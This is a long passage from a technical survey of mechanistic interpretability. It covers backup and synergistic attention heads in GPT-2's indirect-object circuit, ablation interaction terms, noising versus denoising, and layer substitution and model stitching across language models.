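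If the method used the logit difference instead of E, the growth would be J between u and S, with S treated as one component. The change from d(u) to d(u|S) is the sum of all the interaction terms that link u to members of S. With three primary heads in S, the sum has three pair terms, three terms for groups of three and one term for all four heads. In the example with three copies, setting S = {R1, R2} exposes R3 even though every pair term is 0. For IOI the larger groups matter little, since a version with only the pair terms did almost as well. Scoring the 141 candidate heads in GPT-2 small takes 284 runs over the prompts, two for each candidate and two shared ones.

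The paper also proves that some measurements of the intact model cannot distinguish a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Let q be 1 while the primary set works and 0 after its removal. A backup b and an irrelevant unit n both have activation 1, and the logits are

z = z_base + [q + (1 − q)·a_b]·w,

where a_b is the backup's activation and w is some change to the logits that affects the probabilities. The unit n does not appear in the formula. In the intact model q = 1, so the bracket equals 1 whatever a_b is. Ablating b changes nothing, and the gradient with respect to a_b is (1 − q)·w = 0. Ablating n changes nothing either, and its gradient is also 0. The two units have the same activation, the same gradient and the same single effect, so any score computed from these three quantities must give them equal values. With the primary set removed, q = 0 and the bracket equals a_b. Ablating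 b now removes w, while ablating n still does nothing.

The proof covers only facts about one unit at a time, so measurements of how two units act together in the intact model can fall outside it. In the same example, the gradient with respect to a_b changes as q changes, whereas the gradient for n is always 0. Removing the primary set alone does not hurt performance either, so whether the primary set or b counts as the backup depends only on which one the analyst starts with.

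The real circuit shows the same pattern less cleanly. On the paper's IOI prompts the intact logit difference was 2.57, and zero ablation lowered it as follows:

| Ablated heads | Sum of single effects | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

If we treat each group as one component, J = 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = +0.72. About half of the logit difference remains after ablating all 11 heads, so other components must contribute to it too.

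The paper tested whether the method recovers the eight backups by ranking all the candidate heads and computing the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head.

| Basis of the ranking | AUC |
|---|---|
| Single ablation in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
| Size of effect after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
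| Conditional co-ablation | 0.941 |
| Firing together with the name movers, intact model | 0.93 |
| Attention to the correct name, intact model | 0.96 |

Comparing the two states seems to matter more than how each state is measured. Taking the same difference with a gradient-based score gave 0.938. The last two rows also show that an analyst who already knows the name movers, or what they attend to, can find plenty of evidence about the backups in the intact model.

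The ranking had an AUC of 0.941, but only four of its top eight heads were documented backups. Freezing heads tests the ranking without relying on those labels. After removing the name movers, the experimenters held the top eight heads at their outputs from the intact model, and the logit difference fell by a further 0.90. Freezing the documented backups lowered it by 0.57, and freezing eight random heads lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation. The heads that the method selects therefore carry part of the repair, whether or not they were documented as backups.

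### Three backup heads that hardly respond

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured J between each of the eight documented backups and the three name movers as a group. For three backups (L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0), J was at most 0.02 in magnitude. In a third measurement, Ahmad and colleagues gradually swapped the names carried by two name movers, L9H6 and L9H9, and recorded how later heads responded. Their slopes are shown below with the sign reversed, so a positive number means that a head contributes more as the name movers' signal weakens.

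| Head | Behaviour in the intact model | Single effect | J with the name movers | Response to the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L11H2 | Favours the repeated name | −0.36 | +0.60 | 0.127 |
| L10H2 | Copies both names | +0.05 | +0.26 | 0.084 |
| L10H6 | Like a name mover | +0.18 | +0.10 | 0.012 |
| L11H9 | Copies both names | +0.05 | +0.07 | 0.018 |
| L9H7 | Writes against the repeated name | +0.34 | +0.03 | cannot respond |
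| L10H1 | Like a name mover | +0.11 | +0.02 | 0.004 |
| L9H0 | Like a name mover | −0.02 | +0.01 | cannot respond |
| L10H10 | Like a name mover | +0.11 | −0.02 | 0.018 |

L11H2 and L10H2 rank highest on both measures and account for about 80% of the total J. Neither behaves like a name mover in the intact model. Three of the four heads that do behave like one have almost no interaction with the name movers. The responses of L10H6 and L10H1 to the swap are too small to distinguish from zero.

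These results are hard to reconcile with an AUC of 0.941 for the same eight heads. Both studies used the same three name movers and eight backups, so the choice of heads cannot explain the discrepancy. Vaidyanathan and colleagues took their replacement values from matched sentences with three unrelated names, while *Conditional Co-Ablation* mainly used zeros. But its AUC was also high when it resampled activations from other IOI prompts (0.961) and when it used mean ablation (0.974), so the ranking does not depend on zeros. Ruling out any effect of the replacement value would require running both measures on the matched sentences.

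The measures differ more. An AUC depends only on order, and the other heads grew by about zero on average, so a backup can rank well with a very small increase. J measures the size of the change, but only for the two names, whereas the conditional score covers the whole vocabulary. The difference between the two names made up less than 1% of the measured change for each of the eight backups. A head's effect on other tokens could therefore grow while its effect on the choice between Mary and John stayed the same.

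The conditional score also does not reflect the direction of an effect. Ablating L11H2 raises the logit difference by 0.36 when the name movers are intact and lowers it by 0.24 when they are removed. L11H2 has the largest J in the table, even though its effect on the two names is smaller after the removal. A score based only on those names would show the effect shrinking.

The rest of the explanation is probably how heads came to be labelled "backup". Wang and colleagues chose them by their direct effect after the name movers were removed, without requiring that the effect had grown, so a head that always contributed a little could qualify. L10H10 and L10H1 seem to be such heads, since ablating either causes a drop of about 0.11 with or without the name movers. L9H0 and L9H7 cannot react to the removal of L9H6 and L9H9, because all four are in the same layer and heads in one layer run in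 parallel. Measured by the logit difference, L10H10, L10H1 and L9H0 are not active duplicates of the name movers either, because a duplicate would have a clearly positive J.

The original list may also leave out heads that belong on it. *Conditional Co-Ablation* built a second reference set without removing any name movers, by picking heads that attend to the correct name and copy names but contribute little in the intact model. Three of the five heads in this set are on the original list, and the other two are L11H1 and L11H6. The method recovered this set with an AUC of 0.983. In the experiment by Ahmad and colleagues, L11H6 also responded to the name swap by 0.058, more than every head in the table except L11H2 and L10H2. The method seems to detect a real group of compensating heads, but its score of 0.941 measures agreement with a list that only roughly matches that group.

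### Choosing the primary set

Conditional co-ablation finds which components become important after a particular set S is ablated, so the analyst has to supply S. S need not be complete: starting from a single name mover gave an AUC of 0.94, and starting from two gave 0.97. An incomplete set works here because the IOI backups respond gradually. If R1, R2 and R3 were perfect copies, ablating R1 alone would not increase the measured importance of R2 or R3.

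Including unrelated heads in the group hurts the search for backups more than leaving out correct ones. Adding one unrelated head to the three name movers lowered the AUC to 0.92, and adding four lowered it to 0.74. The experimenters also searched 5,000 random groups of three heads for those that matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. The 16 closest groups had an average AUC of only 0.40, so disturbing the model by the same amount is not enough to reveal the backups.

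Single ablation is a poor way to choose S, because self-repair hides the primary components as well. In the measurements by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, L10H0 ranks 10th of the 144 heads by single effect and L9H9 ranks 12th. L9H6 ranks 142nd, since ablating it raises the logit difference by 0.47. Denoising, which restores one head's normal activation in a run on the sentences with unrelated names, works much better here. It ranks L9H9, L9H6 and L10H0 first, second and third, with gains of 2.58, 1.09 and 0.82. An analyst who did not know the circuit could choose S from that ranking and then look for its backups.

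For eight other models, *Conditional Co-Ablation* chose S by attention pattern, taking the four strongest induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. It then ablated them together with the ten heads the method ranked highest. In all eight models, this did more damage than adding ten random heads, by factors of 1.9 to 22.5. But ten heads chosen by a gradient-based score in the intact model did about as well, with a factor that averaged 6.9 across model families, compared with 6.7 for the method's heads. None of these models has a documented list of backups, and measuring extra damage alone does not distinguish a backup from a head that was already important before the ablation.

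## Replaceable components

A backup compensates for a loss from its own position in the network. A replaceable component has no such cover. Ablating it does harm, and the harm lasts until an experimenter puts another component, the donor, in its place. Let c(t←d) be the effect that remains with donor d in the place of target t. The share of the damage that the donor repairs is

recovery = [c({t}) − c(t←d)] / c({t}).

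A recovery of 1 means the donor restores everything lost to the ablation, 0 means it does no better than the ablation, and a negative value means it does worse. For T and D in the seven-part network, c({T}) = 1 and c(T←D) = 0, so the recovery is 1. Tomaszewski uses the same test for the target–donor pairs of a 24-component network, where each donor is a standby duplicate of its target.

Joint ablation cannot reveal such a pair, since J(T,D) = 0. By contrast, ablating R1 does no harm while R2 is intact, so substitution has nothing to restore.

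Replaceability can also be one-way. Suppose component G outputs |x|, the absolute value of its input x, and receives both positive and negative numbers. Component H outputs x unchanged and receives only positive numbers. G can replace H perfectly because they give the same output for positive numbers, but H in G's place would get every negative input wrong. Experimenters therefore have to test replacement in both directions.

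### What can stand in for a component

A component might also count as replaceable because a constant, a simpler calculation or part of another network could take its place, or because retraining makes up for its loss. These are different findings, and the table gives results for most of them for G, with inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. Damage is the average squared error in the value supplied in G's place, and recovery is measured relative to supplying 0.

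| In G's place | Damage | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.333 | 0% |
| The constant 0.5 | 0.083 | 75% |
| The best linear map of x | 0.083 | 75% |
| Another component, which outputs x² | 0.033 | 90% |
| Part of another network, unconverted | 1.000 | −200% |
| The same part after a linear conversion | 0 | 100% |

The constant 0.5 carries no information about x, yet it repairs 75% of the damage, all of it harm caused by inserting 0. The best constant, which optimal ablation inserts, is a fairer baseline. Measured against it, the x² component repairs 60% of the damage instead of 90%.

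The linear map does no better than the constant, because |x| rises equally on both sides of zero. If G received only positive numbers, a linear map would replace it perfectly, so a result of this kind holds only for inputs like the ones tested. The part from another network outputs 1 − 2|x|, which contains the same information as |x| but in a different form, so later layers compute the wrong result from it. Converting the output to |x| fixes this, but the experimenter then has to ask how much of the replacement's success comes from the conversion.

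The table leaves out retraining because retraining changes the rest of the network. In *No Free Swap*, Garcia (2026) removed layers from Qwen3-8B, a 36-layer language model, which raised its perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text). Light retraining for 200 steps reversed 48–60% of the rise, not counting gains that came only from adapting to the test text. This shows that the network can partly learn to compensate for losing those layers, but not that any existing component could already replace them.

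### Copying and reordering transformer layers

A transformer layer can easily be replaced with a copy of another, because all the layers have the same shape and add to the same residual stream. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) experimented on Llama2-7B, a 32-layer language model, without retraining it. When they replaced the middle layers with copies of the centre layer, performance quickly fell to chance. Skipping the same layers did less harm, so the recovery from replacement was negative. Running the middle layers in random or reverse order did less harm still. Nearly all these changes hurt performance most on mathematical and reasoning tasks. Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers share a form of representation but do different jobs.

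Filling half a network with copies of one layer is a harsh test. Garcia instead copied one layer at a time into another's place and measured the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions, taking the worse of the two directions. Judging replaceability requires comparing this divergence with the harm from deleting the layer. Garcia reports that harm as a rise in perplexity, which converts to extra loss per token, in the same unit as KL divergence.

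| Model | Deleted layer | Extra loss from deletion | KL divergence after copying a neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 5 | 0.050 | 0.036 (layers 4 and 5) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11 | 0.088 | 0.005 (layers 11 and 12) |
| Qwen3-8B | 17 | 0.025 | at least 0.10 (all neighbouring pairs) |

The last two columns come from different texts, and the two measures need not agree exactly, so only large gaps between them are informative. In Llama-3.1-8B the gap is large, and layer 12 seems able to replace layer 11 almost completely. In GPT-2 Medium, substituting a copy is hardly better than deleting the layer. In Qwen3-8B a copy may well do more harm than deletion, although the harm in the better direction of replacement could be smaller than the table suggests. Across neighbouring pairs in that model, the KL divergence in the worse direction was typically about 1.5 times that in the better one.

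Swapping two layers is a different test, because both still run and only their order changes. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, swapped neighbouring layers or deleted single ones in models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. The altered models kept 72–95% of the original accuracy, apart from failures at the ends of the network, and swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. This suggests that the order of the middle layers matters little, but it doesn't show that one could do another's job. *From Growing to Looping* (2026) tested a model that runs the same block of layers several times, so that every layer has exact copies at other depths. That model tolerated swaps less well than an ordinary one, so the order of layers can matter even when each has an exact copy.

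Swapping can still be better than copying for choosing which layers to remove. When Garcia removed three layers from Qwen3-8B, perplexity rose by 10.2% with layers chosen by swapping and by 48.1% with layers chosen by copying. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two methods did about equally well, with increases of 40.3% and 39.1% respectively.

Other recent experiments run middle layers more than once. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) found that repeating layers 18–22 of Qwen3-8B raised its accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro, a test covering many academic subjects. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (2026) argues that if a middle layer is safe to delete, it is also safe to repeat. But *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports that simple repetition makes the output worse, probably by pushing activations outside their normal range. This may also explain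 part of the damage in Llama2-7B when its centre layer ran many times in a row. These experiments remove no layers, so they measure how much extra processing a network tolerates.

### Joining parts of different networks

Model stitching, which Lenc and Vedaldi introduced for image classifiers in 2015, runs the early layers of one network, f, and finishes in the later layers of another, g:

stitched(x) = g_late(S(f_early(x))).

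S is the stitch, a small trained map that converts f's activations into a form that g's later layers can use. It is usually affine: it multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant vector. The weights of f and g stay fixed. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) distinguishes two ways to fit S. Direct matching fits S so that its output resembles g's own activations, while task loss matching trains S to reduce the stitched network's loss on the task.

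In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) joined smaller and larger models from the same family by matching activations.

| Family | Smaller model's early layers, larger model's later layers | Larger model's early layers, smaller model's later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia (70M and 160M) | +27% | +17% |
| GPT-2 (small and medium) | +11% | +9.1% |
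| Gemma-2 (2B and 9B) | +39% | +8.3% |

Each figure is the rise in loss over the intact model that supplied the later layers. The larger model's early layers were the better replacements in all three families. The stitch seems to lose little of the smaller model's information, since converting its activations into the larger model's form and back raised its loss by less than 1%. More likely, the larger model's later layers need something that the smaller model's early layers do not compute. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) requires a good stitch in each direction before calling two representations functionally similar, whereas replaceability requires a good stitch in only one direction.

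Even networks of different designs can exchange parts. In *NinaXander*, Kotama, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) joined Pythia, a transformer, to RWKV, which processes text through a running state instead of looking back at every earlier token. They connected the two models with a trained adapter about 2% of their combined size. When Pythia's first 5 layers replaced RWKV's and fed into RWKV's other 27, accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not differ significantly from that of RWKV alone. However, the joined models predicted Wikipedia text much worse than the originals did. The adapter had been trained only on instruction data, so the success depended on both the measure and the kind of text.

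Layers from two versions of the same model may work together without a stitching layer. *Represented but misread* (2026) joined lower layers from a model before its final stages of training directly to upper layers from a later version, and the reverse. The hybrids could generally still judge texts. One judged them better than either original model, so a high score alone does not show that the donor layers do what the layers they replaced did.

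### Degeneracy

Biologists use "degeneracy" for structurally different parts that can perform the same function. In the genetic code, for instance, several different triplets of DNA letters specify the same amino acid. Tononi, Sporns and Edelman proposed a mathematical measure of degeneracy in 1999, and Edelman and Gally collected examples at many levels of biology in 2001. They reserve "redundancy" for identical parts that do the same thing. Here, R1 and R2 are redundant whether or not they work in the same way, because the definition concerns only what happens when they fail.

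Degenerate parts need not look alike, so comparing the weights or activity of a donor and target may miss a usable donor. Barrett and colleagues describe a similar pattern across whole networks. In networks trained on the same task from different random starting points, individual neurons differed, but groups of them represented overlapping information. Degenerate parts can also agree in one setting and differ in another, as G and H do for positive and negative numbers. A substitution that works on one set of inputs is therefore weak evidence that it will work on others.

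### Tolerance, and other routes to the same score

A donor component can pass a substitution test without performing the target's function. The rest of the network may be robust to the change, or the donor may restore the score through a different mechanism.

Tolerance is easier to check. Deleting the target shows how much damage there is to repair, and inserting unrelated material of the same size shows whether the repair depends on the particular donor. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) used the second control on pairs of model versions that responded differently to biasing cues in a prompt. It replaced one version's attention patterns, which set how much each token position takes from the others, with the other's. In the Tulu models, replacing them in a group of middle layers transferred 88–89% of the difference in behaviour. Random sets of six layers from outside the suspected circuit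 transferred less than 30% in all 80 tests.

Other routes are a bigger worry when the experiment includes a trained stitch. Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, trained one network on plain patches of colour and another on greyscale digits. They then trained a stitch from the colour network into the digit network, with each colour standing for one class. The stitched network classified colour patches with 100% accuracy at every layer they tried. Even clusters of random numbers, one per class, reached 96.6% when stitched in before the third block of an ImageNet classifier, and 100% when stitched in later. The stitch apparently needs only well-separated classes, which it can translate into whatever form the later layers use.

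Balogh and Jelasity (2024), in *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity*, attribute such successes to activations unlike those the later layers normally receive. They stitched networks to themselves, skipping or repeating layers, and checked whether each layer's best match was itself. When the stitching map was trained on the task loss, this held for only 64% of layers in ResNet-18, an image classifier, and 24% in a small vision transformer. When the map was fitted directly to the target layer's activations, it held for 100% in both. So the success of a task-trained linear map in replacing several layers does not show that those layers computed something linear.

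Direct matching can also be too strict, because it penalises differences that don't affect the later layers. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2025), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, change the training images instead. For each image x, they construct an image x′ that f represents in almost the same way, and fit the stitch to reproduce g's response to x′. The stitch should work on ordinary images if g also responds similarly to x and x′, but otherwise it learns a wrong translation. They measure how closely the result matches g's probabilities on each image, which is a stricter test than average accuracy.

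One donor network had learned to recognise photographs by a coloured pixel that indicated the class. Stitching this donor deep into a normal classifier produced high agreement with ordinary training images, but agreement quickly fell to chance with the constructed images. Another control was to move the coloured pixels to the wrong classes at test time. If agreement drops, the stitched network was relying on the pixels.

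It also helps to measure what the stitch contributes. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) proposes stitching from a randomly initialised network, which shows how much the stitch can learn without a trained donor. Kotama and colleagues tested what their adapter loses by passing each model's activations through it and back into the same model. The adapter reproduced about 70% of the variation in RWKV's activations when it started from RWKV itself and 59% when it started from Pythia, so much of the error arises even without a change of donor. When they paired the activations with the wrong tokens, the reconstruction from Pythia became worse than guessing the average, so the adapter was using information about each token.

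## Synergistic components

A group of components is synergistic if it contributes only or mainly when all its members work. Suppose a pair contributes V points only when both members work. Ablating either member removes V points, and ablating both also removes V points, so J = V − V − V = −V. S1 and S2 in the seven-part network are such a pair, with V = 3. Synergy can also be partial. If S1 contributed 1 further point by itself, the single effects would be 4 and 3, the joint effect would be 4, and J would still be −3.

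Ablating components one at a time makes every member of a synergistic group look critical. J shows that the members depend on each other, but very different mechanisms can produce the same J.

### Four mechanisms with the same ablation results

Two components could together add 3 points to a network's score in at least four ways. In an AND gate, a later part responds only if it receives a signal from both. In an exclusive-or gate, each component carries one random bit, and a later part must compute whether the bits differ. In a chain, the second component takes the first one's output and turns it into the answer, and nothing else uses that output. In a product, a later part multiplies the two signals. Attention heads contain such products because they multiply the information they carry by an attention weight.

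In all four cases, ablating either component or both lowers the score by 3 points. For the AND gate, the chain and the product, this happens if ablation sets a signal to zero. For the exclusive-or gate, it happens if ablation replaces a bit with a random one, because the answer is then right half the time, which scores 0 points if the score measures improvement over guessing. The two components can be working or ablated in only four combinations, and in each combination all four mechanisms get the same score.

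Other replacement values do produce differences. If an experimenter flips the bits of the exclusive-or gate, flipping either one makes the answer always wrong, but flipping both makes it right again. The single effects are then 6 each, the joint effect is 0, and J = −12. For a product of signals u and v, mean ablation gives

J = −(u − ū)(v − v̄),

where ū and v̄ are the averages. If u = 3, v = 2 and both averages are 1, the product falls from 6 to 2 without u, to 3 without v and to 1 without either, so J = 5 − 4 − 3 = −2. The size of the interaction depends on how far the ablation moves both signals.

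### Telling a chain from a joint computation

Denoising also separates a chain from the other three mechanisms, and so does ablating the first component while freezing the second at its intact output.

| Mechanism | Denoise the first | Denoise the second | Ablate the first, with the second frozen |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND, exclusive-or or product | gains 0 | gains 0 | loses 3 |
| Chain | gains 3 | gains 3 | loses 0 |

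Denoising the first link of a chain works because the second link then receives the corrected value and computes the right answer. Denoising the second link works because its saved output already includes the first link's contribution. Rerunning the second link instead would not help, because its input would still be wrong.

Freezing is a simple form of path patching, which *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops into a general method. Path patching changes what one component sends to another while the rest of the network still receives the original signal. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend it for distinguishing two arrangements that give the same results under ordinary patching. Component A may affect the output only through B, or it may affect the output directly while B reads A and strengthens or weakens the result. Path patching finds a direct connection from A to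 the output only in the second arrangement.

A dependence can also be both serial and joint. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie, in which a drug activates a protein and the two then attack a disease together. The dependence is serial because the protein stays inactive without the drug, and joint because even the active protein does nothing without the drug. Keeping the protein active would therefore not make up for removing the drug.

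A negative J is therefore weak evidence for a chain without some knowledge of the wiring. *ApproxBrain* (2026), which analyses simulated nervous systems based on maps of real neural connections, found one pair of cells with a strongly negative J in a walking circuit. It had no separate evidence of how the two cells were connected, so it reported the measurement without claiming a mechanism.

Ablating one component at a time can also miss links in a causal chain. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if there had been no boulder. Similarly, a component can control an important later component even though ablating it leaves the output unchanged. Mueller expects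 this to be common in neural networks, because signals rarely have to pass through any single component to reach the output.

One remedy is to measure the effect on the next component instead of the output. An earlier analysis of Pythia-70M had traced the model's ability to continue numbered lists to a feature (a direction in the model's activations that responds to a recognisable pattern) in layer 3, but had found no earlier components that affected it. Mueller measured effects on this feature's activation and found a chain of features leading to it, from particular numbers to sequences of numbers to increasing sequences. However, including every such local dependence quickly makes the circuit too large to understand.

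### Why noising and denoising disagree

The AND and OR results that Heimersheim and Nanda describe follow from the definition of J. Start with i and j both ablated and restore only j. The score rises by

c({i,j}) − c({i}) = c({j}) + J(i,j).

The gain from restoring a component therefore equals the loss from ablating it, plus J, so the two experiments agree only when J = 0. For S1 and S2, which form an AND pair, the gain from restoring one component is 3 − 3 = 0. For R1 and R2, which form an OR pair, it is 0 + 2 = 2, which recovers the full loss.

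Heimersheim and Nanda suggest that AND structures appear in transformers when a later head depends on an earlier one. But denoising either link of a pure chain restores everything, so a serial dependence behaves like an AND gate under denoising only if the later component also depends on something else that is still corrupted. This is true of their "Nobel Peace Prize" circuit, where the neuron depends on both the head's copy of "Nobel" and the word "Peace".

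Restoring components together can reveal synergy that restoring them one at a time misses. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) restores a whole pathway at once and compares the gain with the sum of the gains from restoring each component alone. For an AND pair that adds 3 points only when both components are restored, the excess is 3 − 0 − 0 = 3, which is −J.

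Restoring pairs of components is not enough to detect synergy in larger groups. Suppose a network has to report whether an odd number of three random bits are 1, and earns 3 points only if all three components that carry the bits work. J between any two of them is −3 while the third works and 0 once the third is ablated. If all three are ablated, restoring one or two gains nothing. The reverse is true of the three copies R1, R2 and R3, which an experimenter can detect by restoring one but not by ablating two. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza et al., 2026) proves that several standard measures of pairwise interaction are zero for every pair in this three-bit task.

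### Interaction with the rest of the model

Vaidyanathan and colleagues apply the same reasoning to one component and everything else in a transformer. Let h be the component's output on the clean prompt and r the rest of the residual stream at that point, and let h′ and r′ be their values on the corrupted prompt. Later layers receive only the sum of the component's output and the rest of the stream, so the score is some function Ψ of that sum.

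| Run | Score |
|---|---|
| Clean | Ψ(r + h) |
| Component noised | Ψ(r + h′) |
| Component denoised | Ψ(r′ + h) |
| Corrupted | Ψ(r′ + h′) |

The noising effect is the first score minus the second, Ψ(r + h) − Ψ(r + h′). The denoising effect is the third minus the fourth, Ψ(r′ + h) − Ψ(r′ + h′). Vaidyanathan and colleagues call the denoising effect the pure effect, because everything that bypasses the component stays at its corrupted value. Subtracting one from the other gives

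noising effect = pure effect + INT,

INT = Ψ(r + h) − Ψ(r + h′) − Ψ(r′ + h) + Ψ(r′ + h′).

INT equals −J when we treat the rest of the model as a single component. If J is negative, the component being studied matters more when the rest of the model has clean inputs, and noising gives it a higher score than denoising does.

In medical statistics, *Decomposition of the total effect for two mediators* uses the same four-term difference for an exposure that interacts with something it acts through. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, argue that this term can carry important biological information, though statisticians often treat it as a nuisance. Vaidyanathan and colleagues cite that paper and take the same view of the term in neural networks.

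The size of INT depends on how far the change of prompt moves the component, how far it moves everything else, and how curved Ψ is. Suppose Ψ squares its input, r = 3, h = 2, and both corrupted values are 0. Noising the component lowers the score from 25 to 9, an effect of 16. Denoising it raises the score from 0 to 4, an effect of 4. INT is the difference, 12, which equals the second derivative of the square times the two distances, 2 × 3 × 2. Halving both distances would reduce INT to 3. If Ψ were a straight line, INT would be 0 at any distance.

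For a smooth function of many numbers, the general result is a bound:

|INT| ≤ ‖h − h′‖ × ‖r − r′‖ × K.

The first two factors are the lengths of the changes, and K is the greatest curvature of Ψ in the parallelogram whose corners are the four sums. This is only an upper bound, so a large change need not produce a large interaction. Most networks compiled from programs have almost no interaction of this kind, because their later parts usually only add the contributions.

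Real models fit this account reasonably well. Vaidyanathan and colleagues ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by noising effect and by pure effect. When the corrupted prompt changed one word between singular and plural, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996. A comparison within IOI is better evidence, because tasks differ in more than distance. There the correlation was 0.919 when the corrupted prompt swapped the names and 0.509 when it replaced them with three unrelated names. In GPT-2 medium, the correlation with unrelated names was only 0.15.

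The two methods agree when the prompts are very similar, but such prompts can hide part of the circuit as well as the interaction. With swapped names, all four induction heads drop out of the top 26 by noising effect, although one of them, L5H5, ranks second with unrelated names. The corrupted prompt still repeats a name, so it does not disturb the detection of repeated names.

### Heads that matter only in combination

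For the main comparison, Vaidyanathan and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of IOI prompts, with unrelated names in the corrupted version. The table gives their results for the nine heads that detect the repeated name. The last column shows the sum of J between each head and the four S-inhibition heads.

| Head | Group | Pure effect | Noising effect | Sum of J with the S-inhibition heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
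| L0H1 | Duplicate token | −0.142 | 0.181 | −0.147 |
| L0H10 | Duplicate token | −0.012 | 0.172 | −0.181 |
| L3H0 | Duplicate token | 0.000 | 0.544 | −0.446 |
| L2H2 | Previous token | −0.008 | 0.059 | −0.060 |
| L4H11 | Previous token | 0.001 | 0.451 | −0.495 |
| L5H5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | −1.013 |
| L5H8 | Induction | 0.001 | 0.106 | −0.223 |
| L5H9 | Induction | 0.006 | 0.380 | −0.402 |
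| L6H9 | Induction | 0.001 | 0.443 | −0.520 |

Eight of the nine heads have a pure effect within 0.02 of zero, so they matter almost entirely through interaction. All nine are among the top 26 heads when ranked by noising, but only L5H5 is in the top 26 when ranked by denoising, at 19th. The name mover L9H9 shows the opposite pattern, as expected for a head with backups.

If the heads formed only a chain, restoring an early one would correct every later one, so the pure effects would not be near zero. They are probably near zero because the corrupted prompt contains neither Mary nor John. Restoring a duplicate token head may give later heads the position of the repeated name, but that position is useful only in combination with the original names, and the name movers have only unrelated names to copy.

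The 36 negative values of J behind the last column range from −0.004, which is still reliably below zero, to −0.503, which is between L5H5 and the S-inhibition head L8H6. Ablating L8H6 first reduces the effect of L5H5 from 1.08 to 0.58. The signs alone cannot establish a serial dependence, but the order of the layers supports one, because the nine heads are in layers 0 to 6 and the S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8.

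Many of the 36 values look small because each early head can act through four S-inhibition heads. For most early heads in the table, the four values together nearly cancel the head's noising effect. If only pairs interacted, ablating all four S-inhibition heads would reduce the effect of L5H5 from 1.082 to 0.069. Interactions among larger groups probably matter too. For L5H8, the pair terms add up to twice the head's own effect, so without interactions among larger groups, the head would become harmful once the S-inhibition heads were ablated.

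Aghilar and colleagues tested all 1,024 combinations of working and ablated states for ten of the IOI heads. For each pair of heads, they computed J under every state of the other eight. The pair's "synergy" score is the most negative J with its sign reversed, and its "redundancy" score is the most positive J.

| Pairs | Average synergy score | Average redundancy score |
|---|---|---|
| Induction and S-inhibition | 0.383 | 0.003 |
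| Duplicate token and S-inhibition | 0.266 | 0.000 |
| Induction and previous token | 0.282 | 0.000 |
| Duplicate token and induction | 0.000 | 0.226 |
| Two name movers | 0.272 | 0.165 |

The first two rows agree with the 36 negative values and show that J almost never became positive, even when other heads were missing. But the scores are extremes, so a single unusual combination of missing heads can produce a high score. Two name movers score fairly high on both, so J between them changes sign depending on which other heads are working.

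Measuring J can also show that a supposed chain is more complicated. Earlier work on the task of naming a later year had described the first MLP blocks of GPT-2 small largely as a chain. Vaidyanathan and colleagues reasoned that every pair in a pure chain should have a negative J. J was negative between the first block and each of the next three (−0.286, −0.391 and −0.361), but it was +0.134 between the third and fourth blocks and also positive between the second and third. The third block therefore seems to depend on the first while overlapping with its neighbours.

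### Sorting connections into gates

Because noising and denoising detect different dependences, an analyst can use the disagreement to classify them. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, do this for edges, the connections that carry one component's output to another. They define three gates by how a receiving component B combines the components that feed it:

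| Gate | Rule | Effect of noising one edge | Effect of denoising one edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | B needs every input | large | none |
| OR | B needs any one input | none | large |
| ADDER | B adds its inputs | its own share | its own share |

The procedure finds one circuit by noising and another by denoising. It labels an edge as AND if it appears only in the noising circuit, as OR if it appears only in the denoising circuit, and as ADDER if it appears in both. This roughly doubles the work of an ordinary search but avoids testing every combination of edges. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out that the method avoids this larger search by fixing the possible kinds of interaction in advance.

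Chen, Yang and colleagues first checked the rule on a tiny transformer with two heads that each output 1. For the AND gate, a later unit computes max(0, x − 1) from their sum x, which gives 1 when both heads work and 0 otherwise. For the OR gate, it computes 1 − max(0, 1 − x), which gives 1 when at least one head works. Under noising, all three search methods they tried found both edges of the AND gate. For the OR gate, a method that removes edges one by one found only one edge, because removing either edge made the other essential, and the search order determined which one it kept. A gradient-based method found neither edge. Under denoising, the results for the two gates were swapped.

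They then applied the procedure to GPT-2 small. On IOI, they removed one or two edges leading into the same component and measured the change in the output. Removing two AND edges did about as much damage as removing one. Removing one OR edge did little, and removing two ADDER edges did much more damage than removing one. The sorting had used only single edges, so the joint removals tested it independently.

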